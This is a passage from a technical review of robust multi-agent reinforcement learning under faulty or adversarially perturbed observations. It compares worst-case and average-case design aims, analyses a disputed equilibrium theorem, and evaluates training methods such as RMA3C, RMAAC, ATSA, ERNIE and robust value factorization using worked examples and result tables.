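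*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a similar defence that calculates the probability that each partner is truthful. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) describes another that detects malicious messages and then restores them. According to the second paper, robust communication methods often need extra rounds of communication, which add overhead to training and deployment. Attacks are also becoming more selective. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) presents attacks that select which agent to mislead, which of its messages to alter and when. These attacks had more impact than earlier ones, particularly against the more robust methods.

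### What still reaches the policy

The fourth premise is too broad. Filtering and communication can remove most independent noise, and they work surprisingly well even with moderate delays and lost messages. A designer who expects only these errors should probably try a filter before retraining anything.

The errors that remain are mostly those that don't create contradictions in the data. If every sensor has the same bias, or the whole team uses the same wrong map, the readings agree with each other. A carefully faked reading also matches earlier readings. Long radio silences and unpredictable teammates leave errors too, because predictions get worse the further ahead they are made. A lost message can leave two agents with different estimates when they need to agree.

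Training can't recover information that never arrived, so it can only teach a policy to choose actions that work tolerably well in every state the system might be in, as the two robots do when they ignore their positions and always take the same points.

Filters also change the errors they let through. In the Kalman example, the raw readings had independent errors of about 1 metre. The filtered errors are only 0.43 metres, but each has a correlation of 0.82 with the one before, so a bad estimate tends to stay bad for several steps. A policy trained on the raw sensor noise and then run behind the filter has been trained on larger, shorter-lived errors than it encounters in use.

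## Which errors should a policy be prepared for: typical ones or the worst?

The fifth premise is that designers can describe the remaining errors well enough in advance to train for them. They may know how often each error occurs, or only how large an error can get. The best policy under one description can be a poor one under the other.

### Three aims in one small game

He and colleagues use a simple game in which two agents score a point by choosing the same action in state A or different actions in state B. The state changes every time they score. With exact state information, they can score at every step. For example, the first agent can always take action 1 while the second takes action 1 in state A and action 0 in state B. At γ = 0.99, this policy has a discounted return of 100.

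The first agent ignores its reading, so only the second agent's reading matters. If it shows the wrong state with probability p at each step, the policy is worth 100(1 − p). If both agents choose at random instead, they score half the time and the value is 50, whatever the readings show.

A designer who knows p can aim for the best average return. This is the Dec-POMDP view, in which a fixed function O gives the probability of each reading in each state:

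max over π of Σ Pr(s₀) · V(s₀; π, O)

Here π is the team's joint policy, Pr(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀, and V is the value from that state. If p is 10%, following the reading is worth 90. Even a very inaccurate sensor is useful if the designer knows how it errs. If p is 90%, the second agent can do the opposite of what its reading suggests, and the value is again 90.

A designer who knows only which errors are possible can aim for the best return under the worst of them:

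max over π of min over χ of Σ Pr(s₀) · V(s₀; π, χ)

The symbol χ stands for an adversary's rule for choosing the readings within a perturbation budget. If the budget lets the adversary show either state at any time, following the reading has a value of 0, and choosing at random is better.

A compromise is to estimate a distribution O₀ and prepare for the worst distribution near it:

max over π of min over O in U of Σ Pr(s₀) · V(s₀; π, O)

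U = {O : D(O(·|s), O₀(·|s)) ≤ σ for every state s}

D is again the total variation distance. If the designer estimates p at 10% and sets the radius σ to 0.1, the true p can be anything up to 20%.

| What the designer prepares for | Follow the reading | Choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Readings wrong 10% of the time | 90 | 50 |
| Readings wrong up to 20% of the time | at least 80 | 50 |
| Any reading may be wrong at any time | 0 | 50 |

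A budget limits the size of the errors but lets them occur at every step. The radius σ instead limits how far the error frequencies can differ from the estimate, and allows errors of any size. With σ = 0.1, a position reading could be a kilometre off in up to 10% of cases that are harmless under the estimate.

### Two agents on crossing paths

He et al. illustrate the aim of preparing for the worst error by extending their obstacle example to a blue and a green agent heading to different goals. If blue's reading places green slightly to one side of its true position, a straight path looks safe, but the two collide. To prevent this, blue has to plan for every position green could occupy given the reading, which together make up the uncertainty set.

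Suppose that both agents are discs with a radius of half a metre and that the reading of green's position is off by at most 1 metre. Their centres have to stay at least 1 metre apart, so blue has to stay at least 2 metres from green's reported position throughout the trip. If blue gets a new reading only once per second and green can move up to 2 metres in that time, the required distance grows to 4 metres just before each new reading.

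This plan prevents a crash only if the error limit is correct. A limit of 6.17 metres would cover 99.99% of the satellite errors that the FAA measured in Minneapolis, but at one reading per second, about nine readings a day would still fall outside it. If green also leaves a full margin for its own errors, both agents make wide detours, and in a narrow corridor both may fail to find a path.

### The state-adversarial Markov game

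Han and colleagues turn the worst-error aim into a complete model of a team, the state-adversarial Markov game. Every agent has its own adversary, and each time step goes as follows:

1. The world is in a true state s, which the adversaries know.
2. Each adversary picks the state that its agent will perceive. It has to choose from the admissible perturbed states for that agent at s, for example all states within the sensor's error limit. The true state is always among them, so an adversary can also leave the reading alone.
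3. Each agent picks an action based only on the state it perceives.
4. The reward and the next state depend on the actions and the true state.

The adversaries can therefore harm the team only through the agents' own actions. They can also give the agents contradictory information. In one example with three states, the true state is s₁, the first adversary can show s₁ or s₂, and the second can show s₁ or s₃. If each adversary picks its false state, both agents are wrong and they disagree.

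The model is simpler than most real systems because every agent would see the whole state if there were no perturbations, and each agent uses only its latest reading. He et al. extend their similar game to policies that also use the last few readings, and these policies scored slightly higher in all five test scenarios.

If the rule χ is fixed, the game becomes a Dec-POMDP again, because the probability of each combination of readings ρ then depends only on the true state s. The observation function is O(ρ | s) = χ(ρ | s), and everything else stays the same.

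No single observation function can replace adversaries that respond to the policy. In the two-state game, the worst adversary for a team that follows its readings always shows the wrong state. A team that does the reverse chooses different actions when it perceives A and the same action when it perceives B. It fails when the readings are true, so its worst adversary leaves them unchanged. Each adversary gives a different Dec-POMDP, and the best policy for one scores nothing in the other.

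### Why no policy may be best in every state

With exact information, a team has a policy that is at least as good as any other from every starting state. Han and colleagues show that this can fail under worst-case errors. They use the same scoring rules as in the game above, but the state now changes whenever the agents choose the same action. The adversaries can show either state. These are the values under the worst errors:

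| Policy | Starting in A | Starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| Same action in A, different actions in B | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |
| Always the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Always different actions | 0 | 100 |

The first policy is the best one with exact information, where it is worth 100 from both states.

To guarantee 100 from state B, the agents must choose different actions whatever they perceive, because the adversaries can show them any combination of readings there. The adversaries can show the same combinations in state A, where agents that always choose different actions never score and never leave. Any policy that guarantees 100 from B therefore gets 0 from A, where choosing at random gets 50, so no policy is best in both states.

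The adversaries don't face this trade-off because they see the true state. Once the team's policy is fixed, they have an ordinary decision problem with the rewards reversed, which has a single solution that is best from every state.

### Equilibria and a disputed theorem

Game theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. He et al. define a robust equilibrium as one where, in every state, no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy, and no adversary can lower its agent's return by changing only its own rule. They choose this concept over the worst-error aim because it also covers agents with different rewards.

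They then prove that a robust equilibrium exists under five conditions:

- Rewards are bounded.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rules of the game don't change over time.
- In each true state, an adversary's possible moves correspond one to one with the states it can show.
- All agents share one reward.

The last condition rules out agents with different rewards, which were the reason for the choice. He and colleagues themselves describe preparing for the worst errors as a natural aim for teams with a shared reward.

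Han and colleagues, who include all six people who wrote the other paper, offer a proof that such an equilibrium does not always exist. Their counterexample is a version of the two-state game in which the state changes whenever the team fails to score. However, that version does have an equilibrium. If both agents choose at random, no single agent or adversary can change the team's chances by deviating, and the value is 50 from either state.

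The theorem is still true, as a simpler game shows. Two agents must each name the true state, A or B, and the team scores a point for each correct answer. Each adversary can show its agent either state.

1. In state A, an agent can make sure of its point by answering "A" whatever it perceives. In an equilibrium no agent can gain by changing its policy, so each agent must already be right every time in state A.
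2. The adversary must be unable to lower that score by showing something else, so the agent has to answer "A" to both readings.
3. By the same reasoning for state B, the agent has to answer "B" to both readings, which is impossible.

The naming game meets all five of He and colleagues' conditions, so their existence theorem is false as stated. Repeating the game forever in the same true state doesn't change the argument. Their proof solves a separate game for each true state and then combines the solutions. But an agent that perceives B may need one answer if the true state is A and another if it is B, and it can't tell which game it is in. Han and colleagues explain this difficulty clearly, though their example doesn't demonstrate it. *RoMFAC* (Zhou and Liu, 2022) also proves that a game where only the agents' view is perturbed need not have a Nash equilibrium under the jointly worst perturbations.

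The problem arises because the equilibrium must hold in every state. If A and B are equally likely and the players care only about the average, the naming game has an equilibrium in which the adversaries always show A and the agents always answer "A". Each agent is right half the time, and no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

### The robust agent policy

Han and colleagues therefore weight each state by the probability of starting there. They call a policy a robust agent policy if it achieves the maximum in

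max over π of min over χ of Σ Pr(s₀) · V(s₀)

where V(s₀) is the value under π and χ. This is the worst-error aim from above. They prove that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite, and the proof has three steps:

1. A small change in the probabilities that make up π or χ causes only a small change in the value. This is clear for any fixed number of steps, and later steps hardly count. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps changes the value by less than 0.005.
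2. The lowest value that any χ can cause therefore also changes continuously with π.
3. The possible policies form a closed and bounded set, because each one is a finite list of probabilities. A continuous function on such a set always reaches its maximum somewhere.

The starting probabilities can change what the team should do. Suppose the game in the table starts in state B with probability q. Always choosing different actions guarantees an average of 100q, while always choosing the same action guarantees about 50. The first policy is a robust agent policy if q is above one half, and the second is if q is below it. At q = 0.6, the first policy guarantees an average of 60, but this average combines 100 when the game starts in state B with nothing when it starts in state A.

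A designer of a safety-critical system may not accept a guarantee that covers only average performance. A drone fleet that usually starts in calm weather could have a good guaranteed average and still perform terribly whenever it starts in a storm. The designer can give storms more weight than their real frequency, but then has to decide how much more.

### Uncertainty about how the world changes

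Robust Markov games address a different problem, in which agents see the true state but don't know exactly how the world will respond to their actions. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024), for each state and joint action, the next state can follow any distribution within a chosen radius of a nominal one. The set U above applies the same construction to observations.

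In strong wind, for example, a drone may know exactly where it is, but the same command moves it to a different place than it would in calm air. The misplaced show centre in Orlando was the opposite case, because the physics was normal and the reference data were wrong.

Small errors in the model of the world can matter a lot too. Shi and colleagues describe a game between a fisherman and law enforcement, in which the fisherman loses the licence after 100 punishments. One parameter is 0.049 in one city and 0.051 in another. The equilibrium policies learned in the first city end with a revoked licence, while those learned in the second lead to no punishments. The robust solution is the same in both cities.

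In these games, nature picks the worst distribution separately for each state and joint action, so a planner can solve the game one state at a time. That doesn't work when readings can be wrong, because one reading can come from several true states and the agent has to respond to it the same way in all of them.

One obstacle in research on robust Markov games was that the amount of data needed grew with the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, but only 50 individual ones. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) avoids this growth even when the number of states is infinite. Its policies still act on the true current state, so the guarantees don't cover faulty sensors.

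### Is planning for the worst too cautious?

A dirty lens causes errors regardless of how much they harm the team, and the errors from ten dirty lenses aren't coordinated. If ten agents each independently have a 5% chance of an error in the most harmful direction, all ten will almost never have one at the same moment. A policy that prepares for that case may sacrifice performance unnecessarily.

The two-state game supports this objection. He et al. found that the return from choosing at random held steady as the adversaries became more active, while the returns of the other policies fell. But they tested only adversaries that altered readings more than half the time. If a reading is altered with probability p, following it returns 100(1 − p) on average, while choosing at random returns 50. The ordinary policy would therefore have earned more than random choice with any sensor that is right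 more than half the time.

In larger tests, the difference in harm between typical and worst-case errors varies widely. In one task, Han and colleagues had three agents cover three landmarks. MAPPO scored −382 with exact information, −524 with random errors and −572 with errors picked by a trained adversary, so random errors lowered the score about three quarters as much as the adversary's errors did. In another task, in which two agents had to tell each other where to go, random errors lowered MADDPG's score only 39% as much as the adversary's did. The adversaries had trained against other policies, so errors tailored to these teams would probably have done more damage.

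In StarCraft tests by Zhou and Liu, random errors did almost no harm, but carefully chosen errors of the same size did severe harm. The errors in those tests were at most 0.1, while those in the landmark task could reach 1. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the objection may be strongest for small errors, which rarely cause harm unless somebody chooses them.

Preparing for the worst can also help with ordinary noise. He et al. trained policies against adversaries and compared them with policies from two other methods in five scenarios. With random noise, the adversarially trained policies did best in three scenarios and about as well as the others in a fourth. With exact information, they did best in only one. But the random noise had a standard deviation of 1, so these results don't show how the policies would do with a good sensor.

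#### Tampering

Preparing for the worst errors makes more sense when someone chooses the errors deliberately. Few attackers know the true state, the policy and every agent's readings, as the adversaries in worst-case models do. But a policy that guarantees a certain return against the strongest adversary within a given error budget guarantees at least that return against every weaker one.

A limit on the error is harder to justify when an attacker controls the sensor, because the attacker can usually report any value, however accurate the sensor normally is. The limit has to come from something the attacker can't alter, such as a check that rejects any position more than 2 metres from where the drone could have flown. Without such a check, the designer may have to assume that the reading is useless.

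#### Unknown distributions and rare crashes

Designers seldom know the distribution of natural errors well, especially for large errors. A Gaussian that matches the 95th-percentile satellite positioning error in Minneapolis gives about a 1 in 55 million chance of an error above 4 metres. But in the FAA's measurements, at least 1 reading in 10,000 was that far off.

The difference matters when failures are rare but severe. Suppose that the penalty is 1 for blue's detour around green and 100,000 for a crash, and that blue crashes on the straight line whenever the error exceeds 4 metres. Under the Gaussian, the average crash penalty on the straight line is 0.002, so blue should take it. With the measured errors, the average is at least 10, so blue should make the detour.

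So a severe failure isn't by itself a reason to plan for the worst error. Minimizing the average cost already accounts for that severity and picks the safe path if the distribution is right. Preparing for the worst distribution near the Gaussian would also lead to the safe path, even with a radius of only 0.0001, because this adds 10 to the average cost of the straight line. A radius of several per cent would add thousands, making the choice almost as cautious as planning for the worst error.

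Showing that crashes are rare takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the straight line leads to a crash in fewer than 1 in 100,000 crossings, a designer needs about 300,000 independent crossings without a crash. Crossings on the same afternoon with the same satellites overhead are not independent, so the number needed in practice is larger.

Some natural errors also resemble those an adversary would choose more than they resemble random noise. The height error of the vibrating drone in Durham, for example, stayed in one direction throughout its climb. Errors that are independent from step to step would almost never produce such a long run, but an adversary with a sufficient budget easily could. An average-case designer could also cover this case by including long-lasting faults in the distribution, if someone thought of them beforehand.

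### Choosing between the aims

Aiming for good average performance suits systems that make the same kind of decision many times, have good measurements of their errors and can tolerate an occasional mistake. Traffic lights are a reasonable example. If a detector's miss rate is known and stable, occasionally underestimating a queue delays drivers a little, while preparing for the worst possible count could make every driver wait longer.

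The worst-distribution aim is better when the measurements are good but conditions change. For example, a designer with GPS data from a calm quarter could choose a radius wide enough to include a quarter with solar storms. For a team, the set of error distributions should also include different correlations between the agents' errors.

Preparing for the worst error suits cases with tampering or hard safety limits, as long as the assumed maximum error is credible and small compared with the team's margin for error. A 1% meter error is small enough for a voltage controller, but several metres of position error are too much for a robot in a crowded yard.

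A single system can also prepare for both typical and worst-case errors. Smith and colleagues' small cars have a learned policy and a separate safety filter that keeps a minimum gap between cars. A designer could train such a policy for average travel time under realistic errors and assume the worst-case error only when setting the gap. Caution would then reduce performance only when another car is close.

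## How are policies trained to withstand wrong information, and what does it cost?

The sixth premise is that training against the expected errors makes teams more robust, with acceptable trade-offs. Choosing which errors to prepare for sets the training goal, but the learning algorithm still has to find a policy that meets it. In several experiments it failed to do so, even though a good policy existed.

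### Adding noise

Noise injection is the simplest method. At each step, the simulator computes the exact observations and adds a random error to each number. The agents act on the altered numbers, and the rest of the learning algorithm can stay as it is.

The policy learns to rely on its readings as much as the training noise justifies. In the example of two robots covering two points, a fixed assignment performs better than a rule based on readings once the typical error exceeds about 0.62 metres. A team that trains with errors of 1 metre should therefore learn the fixed assignment. If its real sensors have a typical error of only 0.3 metres, its average penalty is 0.1, whereas following the readings would have reduced the penalty to about 0.001.

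Heavy noise also makes learning harder, because it hides the link between what the agents do and the reward they get. In *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to cover three landmarks with Gaussian noise, cut off at two standard deviations, in their observations. Teams trained at a fixed noise level almost always succeeded when the standard deviation was 0.5 or lower. At 0.55 they succeeded 60% of the time, and at higher levels they failed to learn the task.

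A curriculum, which starts with easy training and makes it harder, did much better:

1. Train with exact observations until the team succeeds.
2. Raise the noise by a small step.
3. If the team already succeeds at the new level, skip ahead. Otherwise, train until it does.
4. Stop when the team can't learn the next level.

With this method, the success rate was still 94% at a standard deviation of 1.1 and 82% at 1.2. So good policies for noise of 0.75 existed, but direct training didn't find them. A curriculum has many stages, though, so a fair comparison has to give direct training the same total number of steps.

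These errors are also easier to tolerate than a constant bias of the same size, because the simulator draws a new error at every step and an agent with some momentum partly averages them out as it moves.

Training for several kinds of noise at once reduced the gains. Agrawal and colleagues trained one team for noise in both observations and actions, and another for observation noise only. With observation noise of 1 and exact actions, the first team succeeded 93% of the time and the second 98%. Adding action noise of 1 lowered the first team's success rate to 80%, and action noise of 3 lowered it to 26%. The researchers left out combinations of three kinds of noise because these made learning difficult and the final policies less robust.

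### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training replaces the random errors with errors from an opponent that learns at the same time. Han and colleagues use it to look for their robust agent policy, the one with the best average return under the worst errors. Their algorithm, RMA3C, gives each agent an actor, which is its policy network, and an adversary network. A single critic estimates the team's future reward. Each round of training works like this:

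1. Each adversary receives the true state and produces a false one within the perturbation budget.
2. Each actor picks an action based on the false state, with some randomness so that it tries new things.
3. The simulator computes the reward and the next true state, and the algorithm stores both along with the old state and the actions.
4. The critic learns from a random batch of stored steps. It receives the true state and everyone's actions.
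5. The actors change their weights to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversaries change theirs to lower it.

The last step is called gradient descent ascent. If θ stands for the actors' weights, ω for the adversaries' weights and J for the team's expected return, the updates are

θ ← θ + η₁ ∇_θ J

ω ← ω − η₂ ∇_ω J

where η₁ and η₂ are the learning rates. After training, the designer discards the critic and the adversaries and keeps only the actors.

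These updates can circle around a solution without ever reaching it. Take the two-state game in which the second agent can either follow its reading or do the opposite. Let p be the probability that it follows the reading and q the probability that the adversary shows the wrong state. The chance of scoring at each step is

½ − 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

and the solution is p = q = ½. Suppose that both sides adjust their probabilities directly with a learning rate of 0.05, starting from p = 0.51 and q = 0.5. The adversary starts to lie slightly more often, so the agent starts doing the opposite of what it reads, so the adversary becomes more truthful, and so on. Every step takes the pair 0.5% further from the solution, and after about 800 steps both probabilities swing almost all the way between 0 and 1. Slowing down one side slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

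RMA3C's adversaries learn at a tenth of the actors' rate. Han and colleagues acknowledge the method may not converge, but use it because nobody has a dependable solution for such games.

He and colleagues first tried an exact method, RMAQ, which keeps a table of values for every state and every combination of actions by agents and adversaries. In the two-state game, its values settled at 49.99 after about 7,000 steps, against a true value of 50. But the table needs

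N · |S| · |A|^N · |B|^N

entries for N agents with |A| actions each and adversaries with |B| choices each. Ten agents with five actions, facing adversaries with two choices, need about 100 billion entries per state. RMAQ also has to solve a game at every update.

Their second algorithm, RMAAC, therefore uses neural networks. It closely resembles RMA3C, except that its critic also receives the adversaries' actions. In one version, the adversary chooses the error directly. In the other, it chooses the mean of a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, which combines adversarial training with noise injection.

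### How well did RMA3C do?

Han and colleagues tested RMA3C in particle-world games, including cooperative navigation (the task with three landmarks) and exchange target (in which two agents have to tell each other where to go). The adversaries could shift each number by up to 1. The random noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same limit. They saved the adversaries from the end of RMA3C's training and used them against every method. The table gives average rewards over 2,000 episodes and ten test runs, and scores closer to zero are better:

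| Task | Method | Exact information | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | MADDPG | −388.59 | −487.67 | −537.56 |
| Cooperative navigation | M3DDPG | −390.94 | −478.96 | −515.85 |
| Cooperative navigation | MAPPO | −381.70 | −523.83 | −572.39 |
| Cooperative navigation | RMA3C | not given | −390.20 | −400.82 |
| Exchange target | MADDPG | −45.79 | −55.79 | −71.65 |
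| Exchange target | M3DDPG | −39.55 | −54.40 | −70.68 |
| Exchange target | MAPPO | −37.62 | −86.51 | −109.26 |
| Exchange target | RMA3C | not given | −46.23 | −50.23 |

RMA3C did best under both disturbances, and in two other games that include an opponent. The paper's headline gains of 46.56% with random noise and 54.02% with the learned adversary both come from comparing RMA3C with MAPPO in the exchange target task, where MAPPO did worst. Compared with M3DDPG in the same task, RMA3C's gains are 15% and 29%.

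Without RMA3C's clean scores, it is hard to tell how much performance it gives up for robustness. We can set a rough limit by assuming that it does at least as well with exact readings as with noisy ones. Its clean score in navigation would then be at most 8.5 points, or 2%, below MAPPO's. In exchange target, the possible loss is about the same in points, but that is 23% of MAPPO's score.

It is unclear which teams this choice of adversaries favours. Errors tailored to the other teams would probably have harmed them more, but RMA3C had trained against these same adversaries. Training an adversary from scratch against each finished team would have been a fairer test.

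The other teams had probably also trained with wrong state information. Han and colleagues write that they used the saved adversaries both to train and to test those teams, and the test scores are close to the scores at the end of training. With random noise, for instance, MAPPO scored −569 at the end of training and −524 in the test. If the teams did train this way, the "random noise" column compares RMA3C with noise injection, which makes RMA3C's lead more impressive.

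The result is also surprising because RMA3C scored −390 under random noise without ever training with it, while MADDPG trained with exactly that noise and scored −488. RMA3C's score shows that a policy can reach at least −390 under random noise, so the other methods failed to find a much better policy for the errors they trained with.

Training against adversaries may have helped RMA3C, but it also differed from the other methods in other ways. Its critic receives the true state, while MADDPG's critic receives the agents' observations, which presumably contained the noise. RMA3C's listed settings also include 20 optimizer steps for its actors and adversaries, a setting the other methods don't have. Running RMA3C with random noise in place of its adversaries would have shown how much the adversaries contributed.

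RMA3C's advantage shrank from 22% over the next-best method with three agents to 1.4% over MAPPO with six. In the six-agent test, which used cooperative navigation and learned adversaries, RMA3C scored −3,079 and MAPPO scored −3,122.

### RMAAC with strong and weak errors

He et al. tested RMAAC against MADDPG and M3DDPG in five particle-world games, using adversaries from RMAAC's own training. RMAAC had the highest average reward in every game with the Gaussian errors and in four of the five with the directly chosen errors. MADDPG and M3DDPG apparently weren't trained with wrong observations, so these tests show that adversarial training is better than no preparation, but not that it is better than noise injection.

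RMAAC did less well with exact information, leading in only one game. He et al. attribute this to the usual trade-off between average and worst-case performance. But in a version of the predator-prey game with more agents, RMAAC came first with exact information, with random noise, and with the learned adversaries.

In three of the games, they also varied the largest error the adversaries could cause, from 0.01 to 2, and RMAAC beat both rivals at every level. This is hard to reconcile with the results with exact information, where RMAAC led in only one of these three games, because an error of 0.01 is close to no error. The more likely explanation is that some of the differences are small enough for luck to reverse them, though such tiny errors may really be enough to make the ordinary teams lose their lead.

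### Less predictable adversaries

Training against an adversary that always makes the most harmful error can leave a team with too narrow a defence. If the adversary always shifts position readings to the left, the team can learn to correct every reading to the right, which is harmful when the readings are accurate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* that existing methods often overfit in this way.

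The ATSA method splits the adversary into a director and a generator. The director determines how the agents should misbehave to lower the team's reward. The generator looks for false observations that cause this misbehaviour, and a loss function measures how far the agents' actual behaviour is from the director's target. The director also gets an entropy bonus, which rewards it for varying its choices.

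With such a bonus, the best strategy for a single decision is to pick each option with probability proportional to exp(harm/α), where α is the size of the bonus. Suppose three kinds of misbehaviour would lower the reward by 10, 9 and 2. An ordinary adversary always picks the first, but with α = 5 the director picks them 49%, 41% and 10% of the time, so the team regularly practises against all three.

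Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum and that this yields the optimal adversary. This guarantee is stronger than RMA3C's, but it covers only the adversary's side of the game, not the joint training of both sides. They report that ATSA outperformed earlier methods under various disturbances in StarCraft battles and driving simulations, and that it still performed very well without disturbances.

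Adversaries can also target the interaction between agents instead of the reward. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains teams against an adversary that disturbs observations and actions to break up this interaction. These teams were more robust than those from earlier methods across a range of attacks, and they also coped better when some agents were missing. Coping with missing agents matters for real fleets, where robots probably run out of battery more often than they become hostile.

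### Penalties for sudden changes in behaviour

Another approach penalizes policies that react strongly to small changes in the team's observations, without altering the observations themselves. Suppose a car brakes fully when the gap to the car ahead is below 10 metres, and otherwise not at all. If the true gap is 9.8 metres and the reading is half a metre too long, the car doesn't brake. A gentler policy could raise the braking force evenly from nothing at 15 metres to full force at 5 metres. The same error would then change the braking by 5% of full force. The drawback is that the car sometimes brakes a little when it doesn't need to.

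Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, call their version ERNIE. For each observation o, the algorithm searches for the error δ, no larger than ε, that changes the policy's output most. It does this in K small steps, each in the direction that increases the change fastest. It then adds the change to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ max D(π(o + δ), π(o))

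The sum runs over the agents, D measures the difference between the two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. ERNIE needs no adversary network because it searches only for errors that change an agent's immediate behaviour, without accounting for their long-term effects.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that errors can do to such a policy. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that errors never exceed ε, and that the changes in the action probabilities add up to at most L times the error. The loss in value is then at most

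2Lε / (1 − γ)²

This limit depends on γ in the same way as the corrected limit for total variation distance and has the same weakness. At γ = 0.99, it is informative only if Lε is below 0.01.

They also prove that a smooth policy can be close to optimal if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state. The smoother the policy must be, the more value it may lose. They write that both results extend to teams if we treat the team as one agent that picks a joint action. That works for the limit on the damage but not for the near-optimality result, because its proof constructs a joint policy that separate agents may be unable to carry out.

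The two robots show why. Suppose the penalty for a needless swap shrinks as the robots get closer to level with each other. As the first robot moves from the left of the second to its right, the best plan switches from "first robot takes the left point" to "first robot takes the right point". If the first robot's probability of going left changes smoothly from 1 to 0, it must equal one half somewhere in between. At that position the robots clash half the time, whatever the second one does. A single controller for both robots could choose randomly between the two good plans and never cause a clash.

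A steep policy keeps this danger zone narrow, but the penalty discourages steep policies. A fixed assignment avoids the problem, and so would a random signal that both robots receive.

#### Making the penalty stable

The worst error depends on the policy, so each policy update can mean that the error used in training is no longer the worst one. Bukharin and colleagues found that this made training quite unstable. They therefore treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and accounts for the follower's response. The policy is the leader, and its update includes an extra term for how the worst error will shift when the policy changes. ERNIE did better with this term than without it in both traffic tests where they compared the two.

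In the traffic tests, policies controlled the lights at four junctions. They were trained in one simulated road network, then tested with noisy observations, different car speeds, different traffic flows and new road layouts. ERNIE's rewards were more stable than the ordinary policy's under every change. A version that takes less computation uses a random Gaussian error in the penalty instead of the worst error. It did well with Gaussian noise in the observations but poorly when the cars' speed changed. So a designer who expects only simple sensor noise may not need the search for the worst error.

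Bukharin and colleagues also trained each method ten times from different starting points. The best runs of all methods were equally good, and ERNIE's advantage came from having fewer bad runs. This helps an engineer who can do only a few training runs. An engineer who can do more may get much of the same benefit by training the ordinary policy ten times and keeping the best result, provided that the test used to choose it resembles the real conditions.

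*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested ERNIE in six StarCraft battles and reported average win rates of 97.5% in one condition and 76.6% in another. The paper also introduced a training method called WALL, which outperformed the other robust methods, including ERNIE, with and without attacks.

Some recent methods combine penalties with attacks and delay both until the team has learned the task. Ahmed trained path-finding agents with a smoothness penalty and attacked observations, both phased in gradually, which raised the worst result from 2.5% to 77.5%. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) trains small drones to keep their distance in two phases. The first produces an ordinary "teacher" policy. In the second, each observation has some probability of containing a harmful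 error, which the algorithm computes from a gradient instead of training an adversary to find it. This phase also adds an "anchor" term, which presumably keeps the new policy close to the teacher so that the drones still fly well when GPS is working.

### One worst case for the whole team

Methods such as QMIX rely on a condition called individual-global-max (IGM), which holds when the agents' individual highest-scoring actions together form the best joint action. Worst-case planning can break this condition. Suppose two robots are carrying a table and can leave by either of two doors. If one plans for a blocked left door and the other for a blocked right door, they pull in opposite directions.

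*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* makes all agents plan for the same worst case, the one that is worst for the team. The paper proves that the agents' individual choices then together form the best robust joint action, a condition it calls DrIGM. It also proves that the predicted value is no higher than the true value, as long as the real environment is among those the training allows for.

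The method changes only the target that the scores are trained to predict. Suppose the next state is worth 100 or 40 with equal probability, so the average is 70. In this example, the robustness setting ρ is 0.1 and the worst possible state is worth 0.

- In the total variation version, the worst case moves 10% of the probability from the best outcome to the worst state. The average falls to 0.4 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 60.
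- In the contamination version, the worst state replaces the normal outcome 10% of the time. The average falls to 0.9 × 70 = 63.

The contamination target is therefore

r + γ(1 − ρ) · (average value of the next state)

which is exactly the target of an ordinary algorithm with the discount factor γ(1 − ρ) instead of γ. If γ is 0.99 and ρ is 0.1, robust QMIX is the same as ordinary QMIX with a discount factor of 0.891. One could see this as good news, because it means that some robustness is available by changing a single number. But nothing in this version of the training involves sensors or false readings.

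Most of the paper's tests changed the weather. Teams of agents that control heating and cooling in buildings trained in one climate and season and then worked in another. In the hardest test, the total variation version raised normalized performance from 0.440 to 0.627 with VDN, which adds up the agents' scores, and from 0.654 to 0.733 with QTRAN, a more flexible method. The rise with QMIX, from 0.478 to 0.520, was smaller than the standard error of either figure. An earlier robust method that trains in several environments did worse than ordinary training in five of six comparisons.

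The StarCraft test is closer to our question because it added noise to the enemies' positions, which the team hadn't met in training. Three soldiers fought five opponents. Small values of ρ raised the win rate considerably, and as ρ grew, the gain rose and then fell. The paper used only the contamination version in this test, so it in effect compares teams with different discount factors.

### Does robust training lower clean performance?

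Robust training can raise a team's score under exact information only if ordinary training did not find the best policy for that condition, which is often the case. In the large study by Li and colleagues, tuning alone raised performance under exact information by about half.

The value-factorization paper reports that robust training didn't necessarily lower performance in the training environment and sometimes raised it. It contrasts this with single-agent learning, where caution often reduces the clean score. But single-agent results are mixed too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compares several methods on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with errors of up to 0.075:

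| Training | Exact information | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 | 636 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 3,060 | 784 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 | 1,076 |
| Earlier adversarial method | 2,755 | 291 |
| Learned adversary | 2,559 | 976 |
| Learned adversary, with memory | 3,487 | 1,224 |
| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 3,291 | 1,772 |

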